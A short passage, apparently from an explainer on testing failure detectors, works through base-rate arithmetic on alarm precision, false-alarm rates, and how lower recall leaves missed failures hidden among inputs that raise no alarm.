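| Chance of failure when there is no alarm | 1 in 198,000 | 1 in 16,500 |

Even if recall is as high as it was on the planted cases, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the tester would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 10,500 without losing recall. Measuring such a low rate takes far more normal inputs than most detector tests contain.

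The drop in recall matters most to someone who relies on the absence of an alarm. With 95% recall, an input that raises no alarm is about 20 times less likely to be a failure than a random input. With 40% recall, the risk falls only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 16,500.

Users probably couldn't tell the two recalls apart by counting alarms. The detector would raise about 10,094 alarms at the higher recall and 10,039 at the lower one, but the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 by chance. To find out which recall they have, users would need to check a sample of the inputs that raised no alarm. If 60 of those 990,000 inputs were missed failures, a random sample of 10,000 would include none of the 60 more than half the time.
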